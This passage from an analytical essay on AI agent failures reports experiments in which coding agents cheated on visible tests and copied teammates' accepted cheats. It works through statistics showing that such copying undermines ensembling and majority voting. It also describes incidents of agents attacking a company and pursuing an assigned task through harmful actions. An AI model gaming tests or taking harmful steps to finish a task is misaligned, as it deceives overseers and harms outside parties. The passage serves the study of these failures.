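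Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated. They could not have been copying anyone, because the file was still empty. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

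In other experiments, copying by itself greatly increased cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and showing the cheat as rejected did little to prevent copying. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The hot mess study's calculations assume that runs don't affect each other. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the first agent in a team has a 20% chance of cheating and all the others copy it. A researcher who studies one team will see cheating on either every run or none, which gives an error-incoherence of 0. A researcher who takes one agent from each of many teams will see cheating on 20% of runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.8. Both measurements are correct, but the first is based on only one independent event.

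Copying also undermines the main remedy for inconsistent errors. If r is the correlation between any two runs, V the variance of one run and E the number of runs, the variance of their average is:

variance of average = (V/E) × (1 + (E − 1) × r)

When r = 0, this reduces to V/E, as in the ensembling experiment. In the example, V is 0.16, so averaging 32 independent runs would reduce the variance to 0.005. With r = 0.5, it would fall only to 0.083, and if every agent copied the first, it would not fall at all. Copying also weakens majority voting. If five independent agents each cheated 20% of the time, a majority would cheat in about 6% of votes. If the other four always copied the first, that would rise to 20%.

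The conduct of the agents at Hugging Face was closer to one very large connected run than to 1,200 separate samples, although their imitation was imperfect and at least one agent declined to take part.

### Accidents or shared aims

These incidents lend a good deal of support to the forecast of Hägele and colleagues. Configuration errors, missing filters and exercises that seemed impossible all contributed, as such problems do in industrial accidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of a coincidence of names. Where investigators could identify an aim, the agents were trying to finish an assigned exercise or score well on it, not to gain power or pursue a secret goal. The Hugging Face attack also fits the paper's advice to worry relatively more about reward hacking. Experiments on reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 suggest how training could produce agents so preoccupied with their scorer.

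The agents' conduct looks much less like a hot mess. Unlike the AI plant operator distracted by French poetry, they stuck to their tasks for too long and too well. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in the Anthropic incident, most of them aimed at publishing one package, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked on shared projects for days. An investigator's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls that attack "a major warning shot".

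The two readings are compatible to some extent, because an accident need not be inconsistent. A factory crew that skips safety checks to meet a production target may cause an explosion that nobody wanted, and other crews under the same pressure would tend to skip the same checks. Hägele and colleagues use industrial accidents to illustrate inconsistent failure, but the replays of Mythos 5 look more like this repeatable kind of accident. As far as anyone could tell, harm was not the model's goal, yet it did the same harmful thing nearly every time it reached the same point.

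These cases can't show what share of all agent failures involve an agent working steadily towards something it shouldn't. Investigators studied them because they were severe, and an agent like that is more likely to cause a severe incident than one that gets confused. A confused agent that submits a broken program will usually just fail its test, without anyone writing a report about it.
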